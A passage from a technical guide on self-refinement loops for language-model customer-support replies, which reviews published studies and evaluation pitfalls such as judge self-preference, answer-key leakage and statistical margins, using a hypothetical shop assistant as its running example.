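An unusually high revision rate is an early sign of trouble. In Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. With eight rules and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on each, about a third of flawless drafts would get at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. If the assistant's drafts are mostly good but the shop's log shows the loop rewriting 40 percent of them, the owner should read some of the critiques before trusting the revisions.

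Revising only when a second check confirms the fault can reduce the damage. In the harmful case from the first table, the critic's false-alarm rate is 15 percent. Requiring two independent critics to agree would cut that rate to $0.15^2$, or about 2 percent, but would also cut the share of broken rules caught from 60 to 36 percent. Per-rule accuracy would then rise from 90 to about 92 percent instead of falling to 88.

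Two calls to the same model with the same prompt won't be independent, because a critic that misreads Dana's message once will probably misread it again. A different model, or a prompt that makes the critic quote the words that break the rule, is more likely to catch the mistake. For rules about counts or required words, a program can replace the second critic. The confirming call is needed only when the first critic objects.

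## Testing whether the loop helped

Once the loop is running, the shop's owner needs to know whether its replies are better than what a simpler method would produce for the same money. Several published gains have shrunk or disappeared when researchers changed who scored the answers or what they compared the loop with.

### Repairs and new faults

An average can improve while good replies get worse. Suppose the loop revises five replies, and all eight rules apply to each:

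| Reply | Rules broken before | Repaired | Newly broken | Rules broken after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Per-rule accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent, but all-rules accuracy falls from 40 to 20 percent, because the loop introduced errors into both replies that had followed every rule and fully repaired only one of the others. The owner should therefore report both accuracies along with the number of repaired and newly broken rules, preferably for each rule. Seven repairs justify three replies that run slightly over 60 words, but they would not justify three new promises of a delivery date.

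The owner should also record how often the loop revises anything. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested Reflexion, a method in which a model checks its own answer and tries again only if it marks the answer wrong. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, marked its answers right on all 300 questions, so it never tried again and its score was that of a single answer.

### Who scores the replies

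The choice of scorer can matter more than the choice of method. On ManyIFEval, which gives models the same writing tasks with one to ten rules, Harada and colleagues scored GPT-4o's answers both with programs and with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Number of rules | All-rules accuracy, by program | All-rules accuracy, by judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

With five rules, 42.6 percent of the answers were faulty. The judge passed at least 57 percent of these, or 24.1 percent of all answers. The same calculation gives 56 percent with ten rules. The judge may therefore have passed about the same share of faulty answers both times, but more of them with ten rules because there were more to pass. If it also passed equal shares of faulty drafts and faulty revisions, a real improvement would look less than half its true size.

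A judge that makes the same mistakes as the critic will pass faulty final replies more often than faulty drafts, because the loop keeps revising until the critic approves. Suppose 40 of 100 drafts are faulty, and the critic flags 24 of those and 6 of the good ones. The refiner repairs 16 of the 24 and rewords the other 8 so that the critic no longer flags the fault, for example by turning a second question into "let me know when you bought it". It also spoils 2 of the 6 good drafts in ways the critic misses. The number of flawless replies rises from 60 to 74. If the judge is the same model with the same prompt, and reaches the same verdicts, it passes 70 of the drafts and all 100 final replies. The measured gain is 30 points, but the real gain is 14.

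A different prompt may not be enough to prevent this, because models can be biased towards their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge their own and one another's answers against IFEval's rules, which a program can check. Qwen3 235B was 30 percent more likely to wrongly pass an answer that broke a rule if the answer was its own than if it came from an unrelated model. Eleven of the 12 models showed this bias, though it was statistically clear for only two. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures. A majority vote among five models from different companies reduced the bias on IFEval but didn't remove it.

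Judges can also be too strict. Kutomanov points out that the judge in SEQUOR, a benchmark of long conversations, wrongly rejects 11.5 percent of correct answers. That is about as large as the decline the benchmark measures for a single rule. For rules that programs can't check, the shop should use a judge from a different model family. It also needs people to check a sample of both the drafts and the revisions, since the judge's error rate may differ between them.

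### What to compare the loop with

A loop calls the model several times, so beating a single call isn't much of an achievement. The alternative that takes the least compute is to improve the first prompt. Huang and colleagues recommend putting as much effort into the drafting prompt as into the critique prompt, because stating the requirement clearly helped more than the loop did on the required-words task.

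Another option that takes little compute is to restate the rules at the end of the prompt. In MMMT-IF, a benchmark that Kutomanov describes, rules accumulate over a conversation about images. Repeating them all at the end raised per-rule accuracy by an average of 22.3 points. Mittal's general reminder helped much less, but it didn't repeat the rules, which were already together in one prompt.

A longer reasoning budget is also worth testing. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning usually made models, particularly GPT-5-mini, more reliable on reworded prompts, but made Qwen3 32B less reliable.

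The most demanding baseline is to spend the loop's compute on several independent drafts and choose the best. Madaan and colleagues came close to this when they compared one refined answer with four unrefined ones, and the refined answer won. However, they had no method for selecting one of the four drafts, so they didn't compare the loop with a deployable system. The raters also gave an overall preference, which may not match a count of broken rules. The number of model calls differed too, since four drafts take four calls and a loop with four revisions takes nine.

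Mirzaei matched the costs more carefully, using mathematics questions and models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The study counted every token that a method generated, including its critiques. It also drew 16 independent answers to each question and calculated how accurate the most common answer would be with anywhere from 1 to 16 of them. This gave a curve of accuracy against cost, from which Mirzaei could read the score for the same number of tokens as Self-Refine had used:

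| Questions | Model size | One answer | Self-Refine, three rounds | Most common answer, same token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1.5B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| School mathematics | 3B | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| School mathematics | 7B | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.5B | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 3B | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
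| Competition mathematics | 7B | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Self-Refine used about five times as many tokens as a single answer and never scored higher. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one scored 3.6 to 6.3 points higher than Self-Refine with the same number of tokens. However, these models are small and self-critique is least effective in mathematics, so the result doesn't show that the shop's loop would also do worse.

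The shop can't take the most common reply, but it can pick the one that breaks the fewest rules. If a single draft is flawless with probability $P$ and the drafts are independent, then at least one of $k$ drafts is flawless with probability

$$1-(1-P)^k$$

With $P = 0.6$, the chance that at least one of three drafts succeeds is about 94 percent. The real figure will be lower, because a model that fails on a message once will often fail on it again.

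*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that sampling several answers makes it more likely that one is good, but doesn't ensure that the good one is selected. Selection is easy when a program can check the rules. In a test by Dong and colleagues, the small model Qwen3 4B was more reliable when a program selected from three of its answers than Llama 3.3 70B was with one answer.

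Taking the most common of a model's answers can be much more accurate than letting the model choose among them. Mirzaei compared the two methods using eight answers from each model. For the two smaller sizes, the model's choice was 5 to 17 points less accurate than the most common answer. At 7 billion parameters, the difference was no more than 2 points and could have been due to chance. The smallest model picked the first answer on the list about three-quarters of the time.

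Refinement may do better with stronger models. *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) compared iterative refinement with independent sampling on translating mathematics into a formal language that a computer can check. Refinement worked better for GPT-5.4 but worse for less capable models.

For the shop, a loop with two revisions and a final check takes six calls. Three drafts with one check each also take six, but the drafts can run at the same time, so Dana waits for two calls instead of six. The owner should still compare the token bills, because critic and refiner calls process different amounts of text.

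### Information the loop shouldn't have

A test can also overstate a loop's benefit by giving the loop information that it won't have in use. Most often, this information is an answer key, which is used to stop the loop as soon as the answer is right. As described earlier, using a key this way turned a small loss for GPT-3.5 on school mathematics into a gain of more than eight points.

If a refinement loop uses the answer key to decide which answers to revise, it can raise accuracy without any skill at revising. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of four-option questions right. If the loop replaces each wrong answer with a random pick from the other three options, accuracy rises to about 73 percent.

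*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested five models that were told only whether their first answer was right. The gain over ordinary self-reflection ranged from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. Much of it came from leaving correct answers alone, since the models kept 97 to 99.9 percent of the answers they were told were right.

The shop's word counter also runs on live replies, so it isn't a leak. A human label recording that Dana wanted a refund would be a leak if the test loop had access to it, because in production the critic has to infer that from her message.

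Information from the test can also leak into the loop's design in less obvious ways. This happens if the owner tries one to five rounds and reports whichever number scored best on the test, or rewrites the critic's prompt after reading the replies that failed. It is safer to adjust the loop using one set of customer messages and keep a second set only for the final comparison.

### Blind comparison by people

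People should judge whatever programs can't, without knowing which reply came from the loop. Madaan and colleagues did the judging themselves, choosing blind which output better matched the task instruction on 150 examples for each of three tasks. Hiding the labels helps, but people who designed a method may recognise its style, especially if its replies tend to be longer. The shop would do better to use support staff who had no part in building the loop.

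How ties are counted can change the reported win rate. In the dialogue comparison, raters preferred the refined reply 47.6 percent of the time and the original 19.7 percent, and had no preference in the remaining 32.8 percent. The refined reply therefore won 48 percent of all comparisons, 64 percent if each tie counts as half a win, or 71 percent if ties are left out. The refined reply is ahead in all three cases, but only the full three-way split shows that about a third of the comparisons were ties.

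The order in which two answers are shown also affects which one is preferred. When models do the comparing, Pombal and colleagues run each comparison twice with the order swapped, and record a tie if the two runs pick different winners. For human raters, the owner can randomise the order.

Raters should also mark each rule separately, and at least two should mark each reply, because even experts disagree. According to Kutomanov, the experts who labelled answers for FollowBench, a benchmark with up to five constraints per instruction, agreed only 85 percent of the time.

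### Is a five-point gain real?

Suppose the owner tests the loop on 200 customer messages, and 120 of the first drafts and 130 of the final replies are flawless, a gain of five percentage points. Treating these as two separate samples gives a 95 percent margin of error of 9.5 points, so the gain could easily be noise.

That calculation ignores the fact that both figures come from the same messages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the two scores message by message. If the loop makes a share $g$ of the replies flawless and spoils a share $l$ that were flawless before, the gain is $g - l$, and its margin of error over $n$ messages is about

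$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{g + l - (g-l)^2}{n}}$$

The same five-point gain can then be convincing or not, depending on how many replies the loop spoiled:

| Replies made flawless | Flawless replies spoiled | Gain | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 5 points | ±3.6 points |
| 20 | 10 | 5 points | ±5.3 points |
| 40 | 30 | 5 points | ±8.2 points |

Only the first result rules out zero gain. With the proportions in the second row, the owner would need about 460 messages for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real five-point gain. Mirzaei's 150 questions were enough to reliably detect only differences of about five or six points or more.

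Running each message several times also helps, because a model can give different replies to the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, the smallest difference that a test could reliably detect fell from 13.2 to 7.5 points when each model answered every question ten times instead of once. Miller advises against reducing this noise by lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, because doing so also changes the model's behaviour.

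Ten replies to each of 200 messages give 2,000 scores, but those scores aren't independent, so the owner should average the ten scores for each message and calculate the margin of error from the 200 averages. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error about three times too small.

Trying many versions also makes a false positive more likely. If the owner tests eight critic prompts that make no real difference, and the tests are independent, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one will appear to have a significant effect. When *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, reanalysed a public ranking of models and corrected for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbours were no longer significant. The shop can avoid this problem by testing only the winning prompt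 on the messages it kept for the final comparison.

### Rewording the messages

A loop may work on the test's exact wording but fail when customers phrase their requests differently. Dong and colleagues wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Three rephrased it, three added a harmless extra requirement, and three changed a detail such as the word limit or the task. GPT-5 passed 95.9 percent of the original prompts. It passed both the original and all three rephrasings for 90.4 percent of prompts, and all ten versions for 78.4 percent.

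Part of this drop comes from the stricter scoring. A model that passed each version independently 95.9 percent of the time would pass all ten only 66 percent of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures were concentrated in certain groups of prompts. Because the all-versions score is stricter, the shop should use it for both the loop and its baseline.

For the refund rule, the owner could write the same request as "I want a refund", "I'd like my money back" and "Can I return this?", and count a success only if the assistant asks for the order number all three times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all the paraphrases of a question as one unit when it estimates uncertainty. By the same reasoning, 50 requests in four wordings each should count as 50 independent cases, not 200.

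## Refining replies in dialogue

Unlike many of the tests described so far, a conversation often has no single correct reply and no rule that a program could check. Several replies to Dana would be acceptable, and one that follows all eight of the shop's rules could still be vague or cold. When developers use the loop for dialogue, the critic therefore usually scores general qualities, such as how specific or friendly the reply is. The refiner then rewrites the reply to raise the low scores, and the user sees only the final version.

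Whether this helps depends on what information the refiner has. Suppose a customer asks if a kettle switches itself off, and the draft answers "Most kettles do." A critic that rewards detail will mark this down as vague. If the prompt contains the product page, the refiner can look up the answer. Otherwise it may write "Yes, it switches off three seconds after boiling", which would score higher for detail but could be false.

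### The original dialogue test

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on 372 conversations from Mehri and Eskenazi's dataset (an appendix gives the number as 342). A model wrote the next reply, scored it on ten qualities and revised it up to three times. GPT-4 then judged whether the first draft or the refined reply was better. For 100 of the conversations, people also compared the two replies without knowing which was which, and they could also call it a tie.

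| Model | GPT-4 judge: draft | GPT-4 judge: refined | People: draft | People: refined | People: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.4% | 63.6% | 23% | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 25.4% | 74.6% | 16% | 54% | 30% |

The table leaves out ChatGPT because its published human preference figures add up to 116 percent. In the blind comparison described earlier, Madaan and colleagues rated the replies themselves, preferring the refined reply 47.6 percent of the time and the original 19.7 percent, with the rest ties. For GPT-4, the judge favored the refined reply 74.6 percent of the time and people favored it 54 percent, mostly because the judge's figures include no ties. With ties left out, people preferred GPT-4's refined reply 77 percent of the time.

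Madaan and colleagues found the refined replies more engaging, more interesting and generally more elaborate. Their drafting prompt may have contributed to this. It lists the qualities a reply should have, but as printed it describes "interesting" as "The response is not interesting" and "engaging" as "not very engaging". One of its example replies is "That's just the way it is", which scores 17 out of 30 in the critique prompt. A model that followed this drafting prompt closely would write dull drafts, leaving plenty for refinement to improve. Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in the drafting prompt for the required-words task, but nobody seems to have rerun the dialogue test with a corrected prompt.

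Madaan and colleagues also examined a sample of the dialogue critiques and revisions for errors:

| Step | What happened | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Too generic | 30% |
| Critique | Incorrect | 25% |
| Critique | Wrong score | 10% |
| Revision | Ignored the critique | 25% |
| Revision | Introduced a new problem | 20% |
| Revision | Suffered from a bad critique | 10% |
| Revision | Coped with a bad critique | 60% |

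These percentages are shares of a sample whose size Madaan and colleagues don't give, so they don't show how often each error occurs across all 372 conversations. The four figures for revisions add up to 115 percent, so either some cases count twice or the 60 percent is a share of only the cases with a bad critique. One ignored critique was that the reply gave the user no new information, but the revision asked the user to recommend some podcasts.

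A critic can also repeat a mistake the draft makes about the user. In the earlier table tennis example, the revision recommends beginner tutorials, but nothing in the conversation shows that the user is a beginner.

### Where facts matter

Two years later, a test on a wider range of conversations gave much less favourable results. *Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems* (Jeong, Elangovan and colleagues, 2025) compared unrefined replies with Self-Refine and with the paper's own method, MARA, which uses separate refiners for separate qualities. GPT-4o mini scored every reply for coherence, naturalness, engagingness and groundedness (how accurately the reply uses the relevant facts). The overall score is the average of the four, on a scale from 0 to 100.

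| Dataset | What a good reply needs | No refinement | Self-Refine | MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | To suit the user's profile | 35.0 | 58.4 | 62.0 |
| INSCIT | Facts from Wikipedia | 65.1 | 57.8 | 72.6 |
| FoCus | Both of these | 56.7 | 47.1 | 74.5 |
| Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus | Technical help with software | 57.6 | 46.4 | 68.9 |
| PRODIGy | To play a character | 52.5 | 52.1 | 63.0 |

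Self-Refine helped a lot with personal chat, made no real difference to role-play, and made replies worse wherever they depended on facts. It lowered the score by 11 points on the Ubuntu conversations, which are probably the closest to the shop's support chat.

Human raters also found that Self-Refine made replies worse. Eight raters scored replies to 288 messages from FoCus, and the overall scores were 65.5 with no refinement, 44.4 with Self-Refine and 82.9 with MARA. Self-Refine lowered the replies' groundedness rating from 0.57 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

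The critic's criteria are a likely cause. Self-Refine's ten criteria include being informative, specific and interesting, but not being correct. Feedback based on them will call for more detail, even if the detail is wrong. PersonaChat replies are about hobbies and tastes, so an invented detail rarely contradicts anything.

Another of Jeong and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. They had a single refiner improve factual accuracy, fit with the user's profile and the coherence of the conversation. This raised the FoCus score from 56.8 to 67.5, so a single refiner can help if accuracy is one of its goals. When the same refiner went over its replies repeatedly, the score fell to 61.2. Jeong and colleagues suggest that repetition amplifies early errors. The fall also fits the earlier formula for false alarms, because a second round starts from better replies and has less to repair.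 But 61.2 is above the score with no refinement, so repetition alone doesn't explain why Self-Refine did so much worse.

### Three refiners and a planner

MARA has a fact agent, a persona agent and a coherence agent. Each is a language model with its own prompt, and each rewrites the reply directly instead of passing a critique to a separate refiner. A fourth model, the planner, reads the user's message and the draft, then selects which agents to use and in what order. The agents also receive the planner's reason for each choice.

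Jeong and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks when a historic house in Vermont was built and when its owner became governor. According to their profile, the user wouldn't want to be governor. The first draft gets both years wrong and includes a question about whether the user is interested in the job. A single refiner corrects only the second year and keeps the tactless question. With MARA, the fact agent corrects both years, and the persona agent replaces the question with a remark that the user wouldn't want the job.

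Part of MARA's advantage comes from a stronger model. Its fact agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the drafts and most of the agents used the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet. When Jeong and colleagues used Claude 3 Sonnet throughout, MARA scored 68.8 on FoCus and 67.8 on INSCIT, so the stronger fact agent accounts for about a third of the total gain on FoCus and almost two-thirds on INSCIT, where facts are the main difficulty. On FoCus, unrefined answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also about as well grounded as answers that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote and then refined with all of MARA's agents. A team with a weak model might do better to replace the model before adding refiners.

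Refinement still helped the stronger model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role, groundedness on FoCus rose from 0.58 to 0.78. Jeong and colleagues leave search tools for later work, so the fact agent presumably relied on what its model had learned in training. That might include when a governor took office, but it would not include how long the shop takes to process a refund.

The planner's contribution is harder to judge because, on a sample of 20 conversations, it did better than a random choice of agents but also used more of them, an average of 4.4 models per reply compared with 2.0. An ideal planner did much better than either, scoring 0.80 for groundedness compared with the real planner's 0.58. Jeong and colleagues built the ideal planner by trying every sequence of agents and keeping the one that scored highest. A live system can't do this, because it would need the judge's scores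 before choosing.

The order of the agents also mattered. Among the three fixed sequences tested, engagingness was highest when the persona agent came last, at 2.85 out of 3 compared with 2.66 and 2.68. Groundedness was highest when the fact agent came last, though only by 0.01 to 0.04. Later agents may partly overwrite what earlier ones did. If the shop used several refiners in a row, checking for promised delivery dates after the last one would be safest.

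### Checking replies against a document

Another way to protect the facts is to give the model a document and let a program decide whether a revision is an improvement. Ramji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Refinement of Language Models from External Proxy Metrics Feedback*, did this with a loop called ProMiSe. It answers questions from a document and works on one principle at a time:

1. The model writes several drafts, and the program keeps the one that comes top on the most measures.
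2. If this draft reaches a minimum score on every measure, the program returns it.
3. Otherwise the model writes a separate revision for each principle, making the reply more specific, more accurate or more relevant.
4. The program picks the best of these revisions and decides whether it should replace the current draft. The loop then repeats from step 3.

The revision $y'$ replaces the draft $y$ if it does at least as well on enough of the measures:

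$$\sum_{t} w_t \,\mathbf{1}[m_t(y') \geq m_t(y)] > \lambda$$

Here $m_t$ is the score on measure $t$, $w_t$ is the weight of that measure, and $\lambda$ is a threshold that the developer sets. The term $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the revision does at least as well on that measure and 0 otherwise. Three of the measures score how much wording the reply shares with the document or the conversation. The fourth uses a small trained model that estimates whether the document supports the reply.

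Ramji and colleagues designed the method for small models that couldn't handle Self-Refine. Asking for one improvement at a time makes each revision easier, and the model never has to evaluate its own output. The gains were small. With Flan-T5, which has 11 billion parameters, the share of a reply's words that also appear in the document rose from 81.6 to 83.1 percent, and the share of a human answer's words that also appear in the reply rose from 33.7 to 35.6 percent.

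This is weak evidence that the replies got better. The loop selects revisions for sharing words with the document, so we should expect them to share more. The replies also grew from 33 to 36 words on average, although the human answers averaged 16. GPT-4 preferred the revised replies on this dataset, but Ramji and colleagues did not have people rate them.

Their own breakdown covers 491 replies that scored higher after revision on at least one word-overlap measure, and in 277 of them the score for factual support went down. Some of these replies may still have been well supported, but copying more of a document doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the shop, a reply that repeats half the kettle's product page would score well on overlap even if it never answered the customer's question.

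### Tutoring, counselling and role-play

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may do less damage when they revise. In a 2026 tutoring test, Self-Refine did no harm to accuracy but also gained very little. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTutor*, had Gemini 3 Flash tutor simulated students on 270 tasks, using university textbooks and research papers that it could search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the conversations and the practice questions that followed on ten qualities, each out of 5. Here are the averages and some of the individual scores:

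| Quality | Direct prompting | Self-Refine | DeepTutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the source | 3.22 | 3.28 | 3.36 |
| Suited to the student | 4.24 | 4.28 | 4.59 |
| Gives practical guidance | 4.44 | 4.61 | 4.56 |
| Explains its reasoning | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.61 |
| Average of all ten | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.91 |

Reviewing the draft made the tutor's explanations more practical and more thorough. It barely changed how well they matched the source or the student, and it didn't improve the practice questions. DeepTutor, Zhao and colleagues' own system, keeps a profile of each student's past mistakes, plans the explanation before writing it and has a separate checker for practice questions. Its overall gain was nearly ten times the gain from reviewing the draft. The comparison doesn't isolate the profile's effect, but a reviewer with no record of a student's mistakes has little basis for judging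 whether an explanation addresses them.

Refinement worked better in counselling, with a critic trained for the task. Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026), in *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, trained a small model on human ratings of counselling replies to score each draft on seven qualities. One model identifies the faults, another suggests changes, and a third rewrites the reply, for up to eight rounds. The system returns the version with the highest score.

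A clinician rated the first and final replies in 267 conversations without knowing which was which. The average rose from 4.26 to 4.69 out of 5. The last column shows how many of the ratings of 3 or below rose above 3:

| Quality | First reply | Final reply | Low ratings repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.89 | 4.62 | 97% |
| Informativeness | 3.94 | 4.57 | 96% |
| Empathy | 3.97 | 4.54 | 96% |
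| Understanding of the user | 4.63 | 4.97 | 95% |
| Relevance | 4.68 | 4.96 | 100% |
| Guidance | 3.77 | 4.17 | 76% |

Guidance was the hardest to fix, particularly when the situation was ambiguous or the user was in crisis. Rewording is mostly enough to make a reply warmer, but good guidance requires knowing what the user should do next.

These results probably overstate how much the loop would improve typical replies. Rahman and colleagues chose conversations whose first replies were poor, so a completely new reply might also have scored higher, but they didn't test this. Their safety figures, which the table leaves out, are also inconsistent. If 10.1 percent of the first replies scored 3 or less for safety, the average can't have been higher than 4.80, but they report 4.95.

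The trained critic seems to have helped. Removing it reduced the gain by 0.21 points, though GPT-4o scored this comparison instead of a clinician. Using different model families to write and evaluate the replies also worked better than using one family for both.

A critic for dialogue can also prompt cuts to a reply. Self-Refine's list rewards replies that encourage further conversation, so its revisions often end with a question. The critic in *PsyProbe* (2026), a counselling system, instead checks whether the draft's question is necessary and can have the refiner delete it. This would suit the shop much better, because its assistant may ask only one question and often needs it for the order number.

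Some newer systems try to learn from each repair. *REAT* (2026), a mathematics tutor, turns a repaired reply into a template with advice on common pitfalls, and retrieves it when a similar difficulty comes up. *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue* (2026) lets the system edit both its procedure for finding and fixing faults and the description of the character it plays. Either approach could help a shop whose critic keeps making the same mistake, but a wrong lesson would affect many later replies.

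### Writing whole conversations

Developers also use the loop to write complete artificial conversations, mostly as training data. This is easier in one respect than refining replies in a live chat, where the shop's critic has to judge a reply without knowing how Dana will respond. With an artificial conversation, the critic can read the whole exchange before anything is final. *Graph2Counsel* (2026), for example, uses one prompt to criticise an entire counselling session and another to rewrite it, including the client's lines.

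Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *EMSDialog*, used such a loop to turn 4,414 ambulance reports into conversations between medics, patients and bystanders. A model first plans the conversation, then drafts it and finally refines it. Three checkers examine the results:

- The concept checker is a program that compares the medical facts in the conversation with those in the report, and lists any that are missing or invented.
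- The topic checker is a program with a map of which topics can follow one another, based on official guidelines for emergency care.
- The style checker is a language model that compares the conversation with real examples and a list of rules by an expert.

The plan and the draft can't move on until they pass both programs. The last stage, which also includes the style check, stops after five rounds even if faults remain. Ge and colleagues chose five because the earlier stages needed an average of 4.3 rounds to correct their errors. With an average that high, some conversations probably needed more than five.

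Most of the faults were omissions. In a test on 43 reports, the model wrote a plan in one pass from a correct list of medical facts. Over 98 percent of the facts in its plans came from the list, but the plans included only 72 percent of the facts on it. Across the full system, the checkers improved fact coverage by 15.6 percent and the accuracy of included facts by 5.7 percent. A program that can identify each missing fact shows the refiner what to add.

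The checkers also make mistakes. The software that extracts facts from the text found only 62 percent of those that a person marked, and the concept checker can't look for the facts it missed. The style checker's reports of broken rules were right 77 percent of the time. Most of the wrong reports, about one in six of all reports, flagged text that broke no rule, and some of these cited a rule that didn't exist.

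The last stage is meant to make the conversations sound natural. If a draft described a patient as "combative", for example, the refiner would have the patient shout instead. An expert judged 90.9 percent of the lines in the final conversations realistic. A single prompt with the professional rules and a real example reached 85.6 percent without the refinement loop.

In *Bottom-Up Synthesis of Knowledge-Grounded Task-Oriented Dialogues with Iteratively Self-Refined Prompts*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) refined the prompt instead of each conversation. To generate realistic questions from online shoppers, they had a model compare its questions with real ones and use the differences to edit the prompt. Human ratings of the questions rose from 0.83 to 1.00 by the third version of the prompt and then levelled off. This could suit the shop, because the owner would pay for the refinement once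 and customers wouldn't have to wait for it.

### Do judges agree with people?

Nearly all of these studies use language models to score dialogue, and the models are particularly poor at judging whether it sounds natural. Jeong and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's scores with their human raters' scores, using a rank correlation that is 1 when both put the replies in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.58 for engagingness, 0.51 for coherence, 0.48 for groundedness and 0.35 for naturalness.

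Models and people disagree more when they score whole conversations. Qian and colleagues compared their new shopping conversations with two sets from an older method. For one set, the method used some of the new conversations as examples, and for the other it used examples from CoQA, a collection of human question-and-answer conversations. Ge and colleagues compared their conversations with those from NoteChat, an earlier system for writing medical conversations.

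| Conversations | Measure | Model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues' method | Naturalness, out of 5 | 4.85 | 3.33 |
| Older method, shopping examples | Naturalness, out of 5 | 4.50 | 3.30 |
| Older method, CoQA examples | Naturalness, out of 5 | 4.90 | 2.97 |
| EMSDialog | Realistic lines | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| Single prompt with rules and an example | Realistic lines | 76.3% | 85.6% |
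| NoteChat | Realistic lines | 78.5% | 35.4% |

The model judges also got the order wrong, which generosity alone doesn't explain, since a judge that is too generous to everything can still identify the best method. GPT-4o rated the CoQA-based conversations the most natural of the three sets, while people rated them the least natural. In the medical test, the model judges put NoteChat ahead of the single prompt, but the expert found less than half as many realistic lines in NoteChat's conversations as in the single prompt's. Only one expert rated the medical conversations, but one person's taste is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

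The same weakness affects the critic, because a model that doesn't detect stilted phrasing won't flag it for the refiner to fix. Training can help. It raised the agreement on safety between Rahman and colleagues' critic and clinicians from 0.15 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. The margin of error is wide, though, and the true figure after training is probably between 0.56 and 0.96.

### Which faults the loop repairs

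The loop seems to work when the critic can recognise the fault and the refiner already has what it needs to fix it. For the shop, the evidence suggests roughly the following:

| Fault in the reply | Does the loop repair it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a detail that is in the prompt | Usually | A critic that names the missing detail |
| Omits something on a fixed list | Usually | A program that checks the list |
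| Sounds cold to an upset customer | Often | A critic trained or tested on people's ratings |
| States or needs a fact the model doesn't know | No, and it may invent one | A product database or order records |
| Sounds stilted | Unreliably | Real replies as examples, and people as judges |
| Misunderstands the customer | Unreliably | A different model as critic, or the customer's history |

The last row is the least certain. Rahman and colleagues' system repaired replies that showed little understanding of the user, but it had a specially trained critic, and their table doesn't show how many of those replies had misread the message. When the same model writes and criticises a reply with the same information, it is unlikely to notice its own misreading. If the assistant takes Dana's message as a request for a new kettle, the critic may accept that reading and suggest only a friendlier offer.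 A live conversation has an advantage over the loop here, because Dana can correct the mistake in her next message.

When the assistant doesn't know a fact, the best reply is often to say so. Qian and colleagues used a fixed sentence for this when the product database had no answer. People rated their conversations the most truthful of the three sets but the least informative, and Qian and colleagues suspect that these admissions were the reason. A critic that rewards informative replies would probably criticize them too, and the refiner might then replace an honest answer with an invented one. The shop's critic therefore needs an explicit instruction to accept "I don't have that information" whenever the answer isn't in the prompt or the shop's records.

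## Rules that must hold, change or lapse over a conversation

A loop that refines one reply at a time works only if the critic has the right list of rules, and in a conversation that list changes. Suppose Dana has her refund and wants a new kettle:

| Dana's message | Her rules in force | Her withdrawn rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Compare your three cheapest kettles in bullet points, and keep every answer under 40 words." | Bullet points, under 40 words | None |
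| 2. "No more bullet points, please." | Under 40 words | Bullet points |
| 3. "Are you open on Saturday?" | Under 40 words | Bullet points |
| 4. "Back to the kettles. Which is the quietest?" | Under 40 words | Bullet points |

The assistant drafts a 55-word answer to the last message, in plain sentences. A critic that reads only that message and the shop's eight rules will approve the draft, because the shop allows 60 words. A critic that collects every request Dana has ever made will flag the length, but it will also flag the lack of bullet points, and the refiner will restore the bullets she told the assistant to drop. This false alarm will recur with every reply until someone corrects the critic's list of requests.

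The shop's own rules change too. The assistant should use Dana's name only in the first reply and stop asking for her order number once it has it.

### Persistence and relapse

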